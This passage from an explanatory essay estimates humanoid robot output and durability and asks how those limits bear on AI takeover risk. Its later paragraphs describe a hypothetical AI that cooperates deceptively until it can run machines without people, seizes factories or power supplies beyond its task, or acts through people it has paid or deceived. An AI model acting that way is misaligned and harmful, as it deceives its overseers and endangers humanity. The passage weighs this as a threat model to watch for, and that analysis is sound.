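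Robots from the Chinese company Galbot have gone from a trial to everyday use in pharmacies, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), although factories and warehouses are still mostly experimenting.

Counting only working humanoids gives a slower trend. Interact Analysis's figures imply output of about 2,000 in 2025 and a forecast of at least 700,000 in 2035, so output would multiply by about 1.8 each year. At that rate, it would reach 100 million a year around 2044, which is later than Cotra expects self-sufficiency and much earlier than Lee does. This estimate deserves little confidence because it extends one firm's forecast by nine years.

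Durability matters too, because at a steady rate of production the number of robots working at any time is roughly annual output multiplied by working life. If factories made a hundred million robots a year and each lasted ten years, about a billion would be working at once. If each wore out after a month, only about eight million would be working at once, and most of the factories' output would go to replacing worn-out robots.

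### What the limits hold back in the next few years

For the next few years, these limits will mainly hold back dangers that require machines to replace people. An AI that meant to outlast humankind would have a strong reason not to kill everyone yet, because it would still need people to keep its machines running. A dictator with a robot army would also need people to maintain it. Even Cotra's forecast of "within five years" leaves some time to prepare, though not much to redesign institutions.

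An AI system that planned to get rid of people eventually would have good reason to cooperate with them until it could manage without them, so good behaviour before then would be weak evidence of what it would do afterwards. Cotra suggests watching for AI systems that try to become more self-sufficient. One sign might be an AI seeking control of robot factories or power supplies that it doesn't need for its assigned work.

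The technical limits on robots don't stop people from using AI to design a pathogen, or an AI from acting through computer networks and people it has paid or deceived. They also don't prevent a false alarm in a nuclear warning system. Armed drones don't need skilled hands or a long working life.

The clumsiness that keeps humanoids from running a power station also makes them more dangerous to people nearby. Accidents with them will probably become more common while the limits last. If companies put ten times as many humanoids among people and each remains as likely to fall over, about ten times as many will fall.
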